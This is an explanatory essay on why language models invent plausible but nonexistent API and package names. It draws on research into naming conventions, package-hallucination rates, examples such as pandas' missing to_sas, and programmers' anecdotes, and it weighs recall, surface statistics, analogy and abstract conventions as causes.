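# Does a language model need to understand naming conventions to invent plausible API names?

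## What is an invented API name, and what structure do real names have?

An invented API name is one that a language model writes into a program even though it doesn't exist in the software the program uses. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of names through which one piece of software can use another's services. A line with an invented name looks right, but the program fails when it reaches that line.

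Programmers use such names constantly because few of them write all their own code. They load a *library*, a collection of code that other people wrote, and call its *functions*. A function is a named piece of code that does a particular job, such as taking a file and returning a table. A function that belongs to a particular object, such as a table, is a *method*. Functions are grouped into *modules*, and programmers download libraries by name as *packages*. The names of all of these, including packages, are API names, and a model can invent any of them.

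Invented API names tend to look plausible. Some people take this as a sign that the model has learned programmers' naming conventions. Others reply that a model that has seen enough names can combine familiar pieces without having learned any convention. Judging between these views requires knowing how a model writes a name and what patterns it could learn from real ones.

### How a model writes a name

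A language model handles text in small pieces, or *tokens*: whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This is next-token prediction. A name that takes several tokens therefore comes out in steps, and its probability is a product:

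$$P(t_1 \dots t_n \mid c) = P(t_1 \mid c) \times P(t_2 \mid c, t_1) \times \dots \times P(t_n \mid c, t_1 \dots t_{n-1})$$

Here $c$ is the text before the name and $t_1$ to $t_n$ are its tokens. No factor in the product represents whether the finished name exists. Training raises the probability of real names because the training text contains many of them, but the model has no list of a library's functions to check against unless someone has connected it to one. A name that has never existed can therefore have a high probability if each token is likely given the text before it.

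A programmer would see two meaningful parts in `read_csv`, "read" and "csv". Such parts are usually called *subtokens*. They need not match the model's tokens, because the tokenizer, the program that splits text for the model, may split the name in other places.

### Four layers of structure

A *naming convention* is a regularity that links the form of names to one another or to what the named things do. Conventions come in layers: format, grammar, the pattern of a single library, and the link between a name and the code's behaviour. Some layers take much more knowledge to follow than others.

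Format is the part of a name's structure that requires the least understanding, since one could follow nearly all of its rules without knowing what any of the words mean. A name cannot normally contain spaces, so programmers join its words with underscores, as in `read_csv` (snake_case), or with capitals, as in `getRawArguments` (camelCase) and `GetUserToken` (UpperCamelCase). Some communities have written rules for which to use. *RFC 0430*, a proposal that made the Rust language's informal conventions official, reserves UpperCamelCase for type-level constructs (roughly, the kinds of thing a program handles) and snake_case for value-level ones (the things themselves). Rust's *Casing conforms to RFC 430 (C-CASE)* even prescribes `Uuid` over `UUID` and `btree_map` over `b_tree_map`.

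Grammar takes more. Newman, AlSuhaibani and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generation, Structure, and Semantics of Grammar Patterns in Source Code*, worked it out by hand for 1,335 names. They went round 20 open-source systems, taking one random name from each in turn, until they had 267 names of each of five kinds: functions, classes, parameters, attributes and declared variables. They split every name into words, gave each word a part of speech, and had two more annotators check the result. The sequence of tags is the name's *grammar pattern*. `GetUserToken` has the pattern verb, noun modifier, noun, and so do `RunUserQuery` and `WriteAccessToken`, which share hardly a word with it. ("Noun modifier" covers adjectives and also nouns that do an adjective's work, like "user" in "user token".)

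For functions, these were the commonest patterns:

| Grammar pattern | Example | Share of 267 function names |
|---|---|---|
| verb, modifier, noun | check gl support | 17.2% |
| verb, noun | read subframe | 9.7% |
| verb, modifier, modifier, noun | get max shingle diff | 6.4% |
| modifier, noun | deep stub | 5.6% |
| verb, modifier, plural noun | get raw arguments | 3.7% |

In function names, the verb usually comes before its object. The only pattern in the table without a verb often implies one. For example, the function named "deep stub" returns a deep stub, and its programmer left out the "get". The other four kinds of name mostly label things rather than actions, and their most common pattern is a plain modifier and noun, which accounts for between 29% and 46% of names in each kind.

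This is only a tendency. The five patterns in the table cover just 43% of the function names, which showed 96 different patterns in all. A word's role also isn't always clear from its spelling. The best of three automatic taggers that Newman and colleagues tried fully matched the human tags on only half of the function names. Samples of 267 also leave a margin of error of about six percentage points. The systems were in C, C++, Java and a little C#, whereas the running example below comes from Python. The patterns differed little between C, C++ and Java, so Python is probably broadly similar, but the study didn't test this.

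Individual libraries also have their own naming patterns. In pandas, a Python library for working with tables of data, the main table object is the `DataFrame`. Programmers use `read_csv` to load a file of comma-separated values and `to_csv` to write one. pandas' *Input/output* reference page lists thirteen such pairs, including `read_json` with `to_json` and `read_parquet` with `to_parquet`. The pattern also covers where a name sits. pandas' *IO tools (text, CSV, HDF5, ...)* explains that readers are top-level functions of the library and the corresponding writers are methods of the object, so the full names are `pandas.read_csv` and `DataFrame.to_csv`. Location also matters when modules nest. In Python's `os.path.join`, the function `join` is in the module `path`, which belongs to `os`.

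A library's names can depart from the usual grammar of function names. In pandas, `read_csv` is a verb and a noun, but its counterpart, `to_csv`, has no verb. *On the Structure and Semantics of Identifier Names Containing Closed Syntactic Category* (Newman, Peruma and colleagues, 2025) covers the small words in names, such as prepositions and conjunctions. By its tags, `to_csv` would be a preposition and a noun. Prepositions were rare, appearing in at most 1.2% of the 279,000 names the team collected from 30 systems. But "to" was the most frequent preposition, and of the 189 preposition names that the team sorted by role, the largest group (38) marked a conversion from one type or format to another. Somebody who knew only how function names generally go would guess `write_csv`, so guessing `to_csv` requires narrower knowledge, about pandas or about conversions.

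The last layer links the name to what the code does. Rust's guidelines have programmers begin the names of conversions with `as_`, `to_` or `into_`, and the choice is not free: in the copy of the rules in Docs.rs' *Enum Naming*, `as_` stands for a conversion that costs nothing and `to_` for an expensive one. Nobody can choose correctly between them without knowing how the function works. (The same `to_` in pandas carries no such promise about cost, so even this link is partly local.)

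Newman and colleagues found looser links of this sort in their 2020 sample. Of 24 parameters with a verb in the name, 22 held a true-or-false value, as one might expect from a name like "is first frame". A plural name was a weaker sign that an attribute held a collection. Of 43 attributes that held collections, 31 had plural names, but only about half of the attributes with plural names held collections.

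### The missing `to_sas`

SAS is a commercial statistics package with its own file format, which pandas can load with `read_sas`. The library's naming pattern suggests a matching `to_sas` method for writing these files, but neither the current reference nor the development edition of pandas' *Input/output* lists one.

pandas has other gaps like this one. `read_spss`, which reads the files of another statistics package, has no matching writer, and `to_latex` has no matching reader. Gaps can also close. pandas 1.3 had `read_orc` but no `to_orc`, and today the library has both. A model that wrote `to_orc` then would have followed the library's naming pattern but produced a name that didn't exist yet. This is one reason to define an invented name by what existed when the model produced it.

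The pandas developers have encouraged the guess. In *comparison with sas*, a guide for SAS users, they describe `to_csv` as the opposite of `read_csv` and add that other data formats follow the same pattern. A reader who took this literally would try `to_sas` next.

At least one programmer, BogdanC (2018), asked in *export pandas dataframe to sas sas7bdat format* how to get a table back into SAS and explained, "I thought that pd.to_sas would exist, but it doesn't". (`pd` is the usual abbreviation for pandas.) He had the parallel right, but he put the function in the wrong place or was writing loosely, since pandas functions for writing files are called on the table, not on the library.

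The likely reason for the gap is that SAS files are hard to write correctly, which can't be inferred from the names in pandas. The haven package for the statistical language R does have a function that writes SAS files, but its developers warn in haven's *write_sas* that the format is complex and undocumented, that the function is unreliable, and that SAS will usually fail to read the files it produces. They have since deprecated the function.

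### Borrowed and composed names

haven's function bears the name `write_sas`. Suppose a model, halfway through a pandas program, writes `df.write_sas(...)`, where `df` is a table. The name is real, but in another library and another language, and the model has carried it over whole. That is a *borrowed* name. A *composed* name has familiar parts in a combination that occurs nowhere in the training data. The difference matters because borrowing requires only memory and a mistake about where the memory belongs, whereas something has to put a composed name together.

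Strictly speaking, `to_sas` is probably borrowed, although it looks composed. BogdanC's question contains it, and model developers collect public questions of that sort as training text. *Pandas SAS Import*, an online tutorial from Compile N Run, even sets an exercise in converting a table "using the to_sas method", without indicating that the method does not exist. The documentation of an R package for SAS files, on RDocumentation, also refers to a function `toSAS`, which has the same two subtokens in a different format. It is hard to say whether a model that turned `toSAS` into `to_sas` would have borrowed the name or composed it.

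This makes `to_sas` a good illustration but a poor test. Saying that a model composed a name implies that the name was not in its training data, which outsiders can seldom check. A *nonce item*, a name or whole library made up for the test, avoids this problem because the model cannot have seen it.

### Four ways to arrive at the same name

A model completing a script that loaded a file with `read_sas` some lines earlier might write `df.to_sas`. This has at least four possible explanations.

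The simplest explanation is that `to_sas` appeared in the training text, perhaps in that tutorial, and the model reproduced the whole name. Borrowed names are also recalled this way. In both cases the name is an error, but the model hasn't generalised.

On the second account, the model relied on surface statistics about which strings occur near which others, with no variable that represents a convention. The piece `to_` is common after `df.`, and the name of a file format is common after `to_`. Since "sas" is already in the text, multiplying the probabilities makes `to_sas` a strong candidate. The simplest predictor of this type is the n-gram model, which uses counts of short sequences.

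Analogical generalisation lies in between. The model treats a new case like the remembered cases it most resembles. For example, SAS and Stata are both statistics packages, and pandas has both `read_stata` and `to_stata`. Replacing "stata" with "sas" in the second name gives `to_sas`, which pandas lacks. The result depends on which remembered case the model uses, though. SPSS is also a statistics package, but pandas can only read its files, so a model that relied on SPSS would have no write function to copy.

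The most demanding explanation is an *abstract convention*, an internal state that encodes something like "the function that writes format X is called `to_X`" independently of csv, json or any other particular name. Changing this state must also change the model's output. If a researcher can detect the convention in the model's internal activity, but altering that activity doesn't change the names, then the model carries the information without using it for naming. If the model does use it, switching the state from `to_` to `write_` should change `to_json` to `write_json` and `to_sas` to `write_sas` together.

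More than one of these accounts can apply to the same model. It might recall one name, compose another from statistics and follow a convention for a third. An analogy that draws on dozens of remembered pairs will also behave much like a rule. The string `to_sas` alone is consistent with all four accounts.

### What would count as understanding

"Understanding" is a vague word, so an argument about invented names needs a definition of it that evidence could support or contradict. In the weaker sense, a model understands a naming convention if it has an abstract convention, as just defined, and uses it to produce names. Recall, surface statistics and analogy with particular names do not meet this definition.

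The stronger sense of understanding also requires knowing what the named function would do. For `to_sas`, this means knowing at least that the method would take a table and a place to put the file, and that SAS should be able to open the result. A model might have only the weaker understanding, applying the `to_` pattern flawlessly without knowing what a SAS file is.

A model could know what writing a SAS file involves and still expect `to_sas` to exist, so inventing the name is not evidence against understanding in the stronger sense. BogdanC knew exactly what he wanted the method to do, and he also expected to find it. Knowing a function's purpose did not tell him whether the library included it.

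People often confuse whether a system *needs* understanding, in either sense, to invent plausible names with whether present language models have it. A single program that invents good names without an abstract convention would show that understanding isn't needed. It wouldn't show whether present models have understanding, since a model may well have learned a convention that it could have done without.

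## What names do models invent, and how regular are they?

Most measurements of invented names concern packages, because packages are the easiest API names to check. Public registries list Python packages (PyPI) and JavaScript packages (npm), so a researcher can look up each package name that a model writes. Functions and methods take more work to check, since each version of a library has its own set.

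Security researchers do most of the research on invented names because an attacker can register one and put malware behind it. For the same reason, they usually publish counts but withhold the names, so the public evidence on how regular the names are is mostly statistics, plus a few names that nobody can misuse any more.

### How often models invent package names

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models for *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), which they presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025. Each model got 19,200 programming tasks in Python, and 14 of them also got 19,200 in JavaScript. Half the tasks were questions from the programming help site Stack Overflow. A language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages.

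Code doesn't reliably show which packages it needs, because an `import` line names a module, which can have a different name from its package. For example, programmers install scikit-learn but write `import sklearn`. So the team took package names from install commands, which appeared in 7% of the outputs. They also gave each code sample back to the model that had written it and asked which packages the code required, and separately asked which packages would be useful for the original task.

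Most of the names therefore came from direct questions about packages, not from within programs. The question about useful packages also required an answer that began with a package name, so a model couldn't reply that the task needed none. This could have inflated the rates. It made no visible difference for GPT-4, which invented 4.04% of the Python packages in its install commands and 4.05% of its Python packages overall. For CodeLlama 7B, a small open model, the figures were 16% and 26%.

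Of the 2.23 million package names the team gathered, 440,445 (19.7%) were missing from the registries' January 2024 lists, including 205,474 distinct names. The share of missing names averaged 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open-source models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same tasks on five newer models in April 2026 and got 199,840 responses. Version 4 of the paper, from November 2026, reports that invented names made up between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions. OpenAI's models had similar rates in 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five with public weights, is no longer an outlier at 4.80%.

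Churilov's first three versions gave higher rates, from 4.62% to 6.10%, and much of the difference came from counting correct code as invention. Those versions took module names from import lines and looked them up in a list of packages, so a correct import counted as an invention if no package shared the module's name. Version 4 removes these cases with a table of about 1,157 known module names and their packages. It still counts a name as invented if a model also told the user to install it, because that instruction would be a real mistake. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Version 4 removed 296 mentions, of which 189 were correct imports. Most of the others were packages that had existed all along or strings that no registry would accept as a name. Modules missing from the table can still inflate the new rates a little.

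Version 4 also compares each package's registration date with the date of the response, so a package registered after the response still counts as invented. The same rule made `to_orc` an invented name before pandas added it. Of the 2,282 different names the five models invented, 25 had become real packages within about six months, though some of those registrations may have been defensive.

Other researchers count differently, and the counting method can affect the rate as much as the choice of model. Python's standard library modules need no installation. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average Python rate over eight models of 32.3% without a correction for these modules and 24.7% with one. In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) counted prompts instead of names, so a response with one invented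 package scored the same as a response with five. Their rates for 11 models ranged from 0.22% to 46.15%.

The registry itself affects the count too. Krishna and colleagues tested Rust as well, whose registry is much smaller:

| Language | Packages in the registry, January 2025 | Mean rate over 11 models, per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 3,391,235 | 14.7% |
| Python | 604,814 | 23.1% |
| Rust | 169,823 | 24.7% |

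They suggest that a guessed name is more likely to exist if the registry is large. When a model follows a convention to guess a name and the package happens to exist, the answer is counted as correct, so the invented names are only the guesses that didn't match a real package.

But registry size can't be the whole explanation, because Spracklen and colleagues found more invented names in JavaScript (21.3%) than in Python (15.8%). Churilov's replication found the reverse for all five models. Churilov suggests that Python names are harder to get right because they mix underscores, hyphens and dots, and module names often differ from package names, while npm package names follow a fairly uniform format. This is plausible, but Churilov didn't test it.

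### When the prompt supplies the name

These figures all come from tests in which the model had to supply the package name. Researchers can also put a nonexistent package in the prompt and see whether the model treats it as real. Krishna and colleagues call this *induced* hallucination, and the first kind *natural*. They found induced hallucination nearly twice as common, although they made far fewer attempts to test it.

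In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote a benchmark of 270 requests, nearly all of them impossible to satisfy, and tested 17 open-weight models on it. Some requests call for a mathematically impossible algorithm, and many others call for a package, language feature or compiler setting that the researchers made up. The models produced ungrounded code in 54% of cases and correctly refused in 31%. An AI judge classified the responses, and the team checked the judge against 138 human labels.

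The 54% isn't comparable to Churilov's 3.63% to 5.02%, because it measures how often a model accepts a false premise, and where that premise is a package, a person invented the name. The difference between two kinds of planted name is more useful here. The models caught the problem 86% of the time when the prompt misspelled a real package's name, but they wrote code for the package 94% of the time when the name was fictional and had no spelling mistake. A misspelling's clear resemblance to a real name can reveal the error, while the only problem with a well-formed fictional name is that no such package was ever published.

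In these responses, the model also supplied names for the functions and options inside the fictional package. One request was for an npm package with a made-up name resembling that of `dotenv`, a real package that loads settings from a file. DeepSeek-V3.2 responded with installation steps and a usage guide, in which a function `config` takes the options `path`, `encoding` and `debug`. The real `dotenv` has a `config` function with all three options. Dasu and colleagues class every line about the fictional package as invented, but these names are borrowed. The model may have generalised by analogy from `dotenv`, or it may have just continued the familiar text that follows the word "dotenv".

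### Names that come back

Models often invent the same name repeatedly, which suggests that many invented names are not accidents of sampling. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each ten more times, using four of their models. The same name came back in all ten reruns in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%.

Some of this repetition may come from the *temperature* setting, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token. In its main runs, the team used a temperature of 0.7 for writing code but 0.01 for questions about packages. If the reruns used the same settings, a model would nearly always give the same answer to the same package question, even if that answer was invented.

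In a more informative experiment, they set the software to discard improbable tokens, on the theory that invented names come from unlucky draws. The rate of invention didn't fall, and on average it rose slightly. Many invented names must therefore consist of tokens that each had a high probability when they were chosen, which is consistent with the product formula for a name's probability.

Repetition is thus evidence against pure noise, but it doesn't favour any of the four explanations over the others. A model that recalled a false name from a tutorial would repeat it. An n-gram model that always chose the most frequent continuation would repeat its inventions ten times out of ten, even though it contains no convention. A model that applied an abstract convention to the same prompt would be just as consistent.

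Spracklen and colleagues also gave the four models a mix of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek were right more than 75% of the time about names they had produced themselves, while CodeLlama tended to accept every name. So at least some models have information about which names exist but still invent others. This result is only weak evidence about why models expect a particular name.

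### How close the names are to real ones

A regular name might be expected to look like existing names, and Spracklen and colleagues measured this with *Levenshtein distance*, the number of single characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. For each of 76,489 invented Python names, they found the nearest real package:

| Edits to the nearest real package | Share of invented names |
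|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13.4% |
| 3–5 | 37.9% |
| 6 or more | 48.6% |

Press reports have garbled this result. According to vpnMentor, a site about online privacy, 38% of the invented names resembled real ones, 13% were typographical errors and 51% were completely invented, which adds up to 102%. Spracklen and colleagues have no "completely invented" category. The 51% is probably the sum of the two closer groups (13.4% and 37.9%), which somebody mistook for the remainder. Socket, a software security company, correctly reported the remaining group as nearly half. Some versions of the story also call the 38% "blends" of two packages, but a distance of three to five edits doesn't show that a name combines two others.

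Spracklen and colleagues take an edit distance of three to five as a sign that two names share a root word, and a distance of ten or more as a sign that they probably share no theme. But edit distance measures spelling, and a naming convention can link names that are spelled very differently. The real pandas functions `read_csv` and `read_parquet` follow the same pattern but are seven edits apart, which is more than the three to five taken to indicate a common root.

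Small distances can also mislead, because in a crowded registry a short name will often be close to some package by coincidence. Of the 104 names that all five of the newer models invented, 81 are within two edits of a registered package, but Churilov considers that test too loose to mean much when PyPI has some 857,000 names and npm has 4.2 million. Still, 54 are only one edit away, and these account for 1,571 of the 2,699 times the models mentioned a name from the list.

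The names on which all five models converge are often near misses, while only 13.4% of the invented Python names in the older study were within two edits of a real name. The two groups aren't directly comparable, since the older one contains every invented Python name and the newer one only the most widely shared. Still, garbled real names and newly made-up names each account for a substantial share of what models invent. A near miss needs little composition, since it may be a real name with one part slightly wrong.

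### Borrowed names and blends

Spracklen and colleagues also checked whether the invented Python names existed in other package registries. Of the 76,489 names, 6,705 (8.7%) were valid packages on npm, and eight other registries together accounted for less than 1%. The models may have borrowed these names, although npm is so large that some matches must be coincidences. Only 133 of the invented names matched packages that had once existed on PyPI but had since disappeared.

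This leaves about nine in ten names without a source in any registry the team searched. Models didn't necessarily compose all of these, since some may have appeared in public text without ever being real, as `to_sas` did. But copying names from other registries is clearly not the main source of invented packages.

*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) traces the history of one invented name, `react-codeshift`. Eriksen found it in instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, although no such package had ever existed on npm. He registered the name in January 2026 as a harmless placeholder, so it is safe to print. He concludes that a language model merged the names of two real packages: `jscodeshift`, which runs programs that rewrite code automatically, and `react-codemod`, a collection of such rewrites for React, a JavaScript library for building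 web pages.

The name `react-codeshift` looks like a blend of `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Replacing "js" with "react-" in the first produces it, as does replacing "codemod" with "codeshift" in the second. The name is also sensible, since a reader who knew both packages would guess correctly what a `react-codeshift` should do. Its edit distance is five from `react-codemod` and six from `jscodeshift`, so the measure would put it in the middle group at most and would not show that nearly all of it comes from two real names.

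However, Eriksen inferred this origin from the name's parts, and nobody observed the model that produced it. "React" and "codeshift" are both likely words in instructions for updating React code, so surface statistics are enough to explain the name. An analogy with `react-codemod` would give the same result, as would a convention of putting a framework's name before a tool's.

The name `react-codeshift` spread by copying, so the number of places it appears doesn't show how often models invented it. By the time Eriksen registered it, it was in 237 repositories (collections of code). He traced them all to one commit, a single batch of changes from October 2025, which added 47 machine-written instruction files to a public project. Other programmers copied the project, and one translated the instructions into Japanese. A model trained on those copies could now reproduce the name from its training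 data.

### What agreement between models shows

Different models seldom invented the same name in the 2024 measurements, so the overlap is weak evidence that they have learned the same convention. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the distinct invented names came from only one model. This surprised them, because their 16 models included three from the GPT series, four CodeLlama models and three DeepSeek models, and members of a family presumably share training data.

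Churilov measured agreement with *Jaccard similarity*, which divides the number of names on both of two models' lists by the number of different names on either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

A value of 1 means the lists are identical, and 0 means they share no names. The mean over the ten pairs of models was 0.219. For two lists of equal length, that means about 36% of the names in each also appear in the other. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest value, 0.342, with 344 shared names out of 1,005 distinct names across both lists. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.176, close to the lowest value, although they come from the same company.

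The current list of names common to all five models has 104 entries (88 on PyPI and 16 on npm), while the earlier versions listed 127. Correct imports had inflated this count too, since 26 of the Python names on the old list came only from correct import lines. The old total was also unreliable, because Churilov found 139 names when recounting the stored data. The remaining overlap is still far too large to be chance, given how many strings could serve as a package name.

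Churilov offers two explanations for the overlap, without claiming to know which is right. The models may have read the same tutorials and forum posts, some of which give the wrong name for a package, or they may have extended the same naming convention too far. For the second explanation, he cites names like `@ember/service`. Ember is a JavaScript framework, and the prefix `@ember/` is a *scope*, a part of npm where only the Ember organisation can register packages. Many npm packages have names of this form, but Ember provides `@ember/service` only as a module inside its main package, so trying to install it separately fails.

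That example could equally support the first explanation. `@ember/service` is a real module name that Ember programmers write in import lines, so a model could have seen it thousands of times and put it after `npm install`. We can't tell from the string whether a model also used a convention for scoped names.

The models may also agree because of their prompts. All five received the same tasks, half of which a language model had written from descriptions of real packages. One task includes an instruction to import a library called PyGlove, and another mentions the core component of Microsoft's Graph software for Python. If a prompt already contains most of the words in a likely package name, several models can produce the same name by joining those words in the usual format. Dasu and colleagues found that the prompt explained 34% of the variation in their outcomes, and the choice of model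 only 15%. They deliberately planted names in their prompts, so the effect is probably weaker in Churilov's data, but all five models did produce more invented names on the machine-written tasks than on the Stack Overflow questions.

Low agreement isn't evidence against conventions either. Two models could both follow a convention such as "framework, hyphen, tool" and rarely produce the same name, because the convention leaves the choice of words open. The near misses among the 104 shared names might be more informative if researchers could examine them one by one. If all five models wrote the regular form of a real package name that is spelled irregularly, that would suggest a convention, at least where the regular form was absent from public text. If the models instead reproduced a misspelling common in forum posts, shared training text would be the better explanation. Churilov's table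 would list both cases as one edit from a registered package.

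## Why might a plausible invented name show generalisation?

Counts of invented names, and of how often models repeat or share them, leave the cause of the names open. The argument for generalisation starts from how well a single name fits its place. Take a made-up case. A company has its own file format, Vorl, and a private add-on for pandas with a function `read_vorl`. A programmer asks a model to finish a script that saves a table as a Vorl file, and the model writes `df.to_vorl(...)`, although the add-on has no such method. The argument then runs as follows:

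1. The name `to_vorl` was not in the training data.
2. The name fits several layers of naming convention at once, and it fits the task.
3. Chance would rarely produce a name that fits so well.
4. The model has therefore learned something general about names.

### What each premise supports

If the name was absent from the training data, that only rules out the model having recalled it whole. The model may still have recalled `to_` and copied "vorl" from the script. For names that models really invent, absence is also hard to establish. For example, `to_sas` seems to be new, but it appears in a tutorial.

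A name's fit with convention shows that some regularity in real names influenced the output, but not how the model stores that regularity. Like `to_sas`, `to_vorl` could come from counts, an analogy or an abstract convention.

Matching several layers of convention also adds less evidence of generalisation than it seems to, because a model can learn the layers together. Suppose a guess had a one in ten chance of matching each of the format, the grammar and the library's own pattern. If these were independent, only one guess in a thousand would match all three. But a model that has learned that pandas methods for writing data usually start with `to_` gets the underscore, the preposition and the local pattern at once, so its chance is nearer one in ten.

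The premise about chance is true but too weak to support the argument. A program that drew two parts at random from a list of a thousand subtokens would write `to_vorl` about once in a million attempts, but neither side thinks that models work this way. The serious alternative to generalisation is surface statistics, and a choice weighted by counts is far from random. The argument therefore needs the premise that *counts* would rarely produce such a fit, which is much harder to defend.

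The words of the task are usually in the prompt, so a model may invent a fitting name by copying them. This weakens what seems to be the best evidence that the model grasps what the function would do, which is the name's fit with the task. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) introduces CloudAPIBench, a test in which models complete calls to Amazon and Microsoft cloud services. One prompt ends with the comment "Get latest upgrade details for compose deployment". CodeGemma-7B, a small model from Google, completed it with `get_latest_upgrade_details`, which doesn't exist. The real function is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`.

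The invented name suits the task very well, but it is the comment's first four words joined by underscores. To write it, the model needed the right format and a sense of where a function name can end, but it didn't need to know what a compose deployment is. The arguments it passed are slightly better evidence. One was `deployment_name`, which a function for this job would plausibly need, although the comment also mentions a deployment.

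### Who argues this way

Programmers have made versions of the argument in passing. In a July 2025 Hacker News thread titled *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, a commenter called simonw wrote that models are often surprisingly good at designing APIs because they have seen so many. simonw added that a model can usually suggest a sensible design even for something wholly new, "once you describe the new nouns and verbs to it".

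Under that condition, the user supplies the words, so if the model generalises, it does so in how it arranges them. CodeGemma also only arranged the words of the comment.

Another commenter, kragen, lets GPT-4 guess how an API works instead of explaining it, and sometimes changes the API so that the guessed code runs. According to kragen, this doesn't work with very popular APIs, presumably because the model recalls their real names.

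A third, bbarnett, objected to calling any of this creative and described it as "a mild, short step beyond a weighted random". But a random choice with good enough weights would also produce sensible names. simonw and bbarnett could be describing the same behaviour, and neither reports an observation that rules out the other's account.

A more ambitious argument is based on training rather than on any particular name. People who followed conventions wrote the names in the training text, so a model that predicts those names well must have modelled the process that produced them. On this view, predicting names well requires something like understanding.

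In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) distinguish *arbitrary* facts, which no rule determines, from *systematic* facts, which a model can predict by learning the underlying rules. Their example of a systematic fact is that 572 is less than 120,523. A model that has learned to compare numbers can get this right without having seen the two together. By the same reasoning, a model that has learned the pandas naming pattern can predict `to_parquet` from `read_parquet`. Learning rules is therefore one way to predict well, but Kalai and Vempala don't claim that it is the only way.

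*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a *trigram model*, an n-gram model that predicts each word from the two words before it, can't reliably complete some sentences. Its example is a pair of sentences that begin "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The model has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" using only the words "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both. If the two openings are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time.

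The same problem arises in code, where the `read_vorl` that determines what follows `df.to_` may be forty lines back. But the trigram model fails because the earlier word is outside its window, and a longer window would fix that even if the model didn't understand the idiom. However, as Kalai and colleagues point out, the amount of data an n-gram model needs grows exponentially with the length of its window.

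Learning compact rules helps a model predict names from limited data, if its design allows it to learn them. This shows only that conventions are an efficient way to predict names, which is weaker than the argument's conclusion. Rare and new names also make up very little of the training text, so a model could predict well overall without a general method for them.

### A name borrowed from other libraries

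The most concrete report in the Hacker News thread comes from momojo, who had designed an image-processing library for work. Its function for loading an image was `image_get()`. When momojo asked ChatGPT for short scripts that used the library, often giving it only a line like `import mylib` as context, it almost always wrote `mylib.imread()`.

The library was internal, so ChatGPT had probably never seen it. ChatGPT applied a pattern from other image libraries to a new one, which is a kind of generalisation. But `imread` is a borrowed name. kragen lists Matlab, Octave, matplotlib, SciPy and OpenCV among the systems that use it, and dimatura, another commenter, guesses that Matlab made it popular. The report therefore shows transfer between libraries, but not the composition of a new name.

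The form of the name also suggests that the model remembered it. Function names usually put the verb before its object, so a model building a name from general conventions alone would be more likely to produce `read_image` than `imread`, which puts the object first, shortens it to two letters and leaves out the underscore.

ChatGPT may have learned only that `imread` usually follows an image library's name and a dot. Simple counts could store that association, because the same function name follows many library names in public code. An analogy with OpenCV would also be enough to produce the invented name.

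The report is an anecdote, without a count or a model version. The prompts also gave little context. If ChatGPT couldn't see any of the library's functions, it had no local pattern to follow, and the most common name was its best guess. The report would be more informative if the prompt had included functions called `image_put` and `image_list`. If the model had then written `image_get`, it would have followed the library's own pattern despite a strong tendency to use the most common name.

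Another report in the thread is closer to composition. jagged-chisel was converting a 500-line text file into *enums* (sets of named constants), and the entries followed their naming scheme only loosely. After jagged-chisel corrected the first two by hand, the model suggested the next few correctly. It made mistakes when the data changed, but after about thirty lines of corrections it could edit the rest as jagged-chisel wanted.

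Here the model extended a pattern to new items, which `imread` didn't require. However, the examples were in its context, so it could have treated each entry like the ones just above. Analogy therefore explains the result at least as well as an abstract convention does.

### A plausible invention without a name

The thread was about an invention that involved no API name. Holovaty's company, Soundslice, has software that scans photographs of sheet music so that people can listen to the music and edit it. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025) describes how he began to find screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in the error logs. The screenshots contained *ASCII tablature*, a basic guitar notation made of keyboard characters.

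He was mystified for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself and found it was telling people to create a Soundslice account and import their tablature there to hear it played. Soundslice had never supported this, but new users kept arriving expecting it, so the company built the importer.

The feature was reasonable to expect. Holovaty said in the Hacker News thread that Soundslice had supported tablature for more than ten years, with its own editor and importers for several formats. Only the plain-text version was missing. The gap resembles the one in pandas, where a reader who sees thirteen pairs of functions expects a `to_sas`.

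Naming conventions can't explain why ChatGPT expected the importer, because it didn't have to name anything. Either a general expectation about what music software does or a frequent association between tablature and Soundslice in the training text would be enough to explain it. This weakens the argument from plausible names. When a model writes `to_sas`, the name is convincing partly because people would reasonably want a function that writes SAS files. A reader can easily attribute that plausibility to the model's knowledge of names.

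The importer's existence doesn't prove that ChatGPT's claim reflected existing demand, either. The people who wanted to import tablature came because ChatGPT had sent them. A commenter in the thread, gortok, similarly complained that the company had responded to a false claim rather than to demand. Holovaty was glad to help users but felt that the company had been pushed into it.

### People may notice only the good inventions

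Programmers have much more reason to talk about an invented function that ought to exist than about one that makes no sense, so stories about invented names could make models look far more regular than they are.

If programmers are more likely to post plausible names, the names other people see can be much more plausible than the model's usual output. Suppose a model invents 1,000 names, of which 100 are plausible. If programmers post half of the plausible names and one in a hundred of the others, they will post 50 plausible names and 9 implausible ones. About 85% of the names that other people see will be plausible, compared with 10% of those the model produced.

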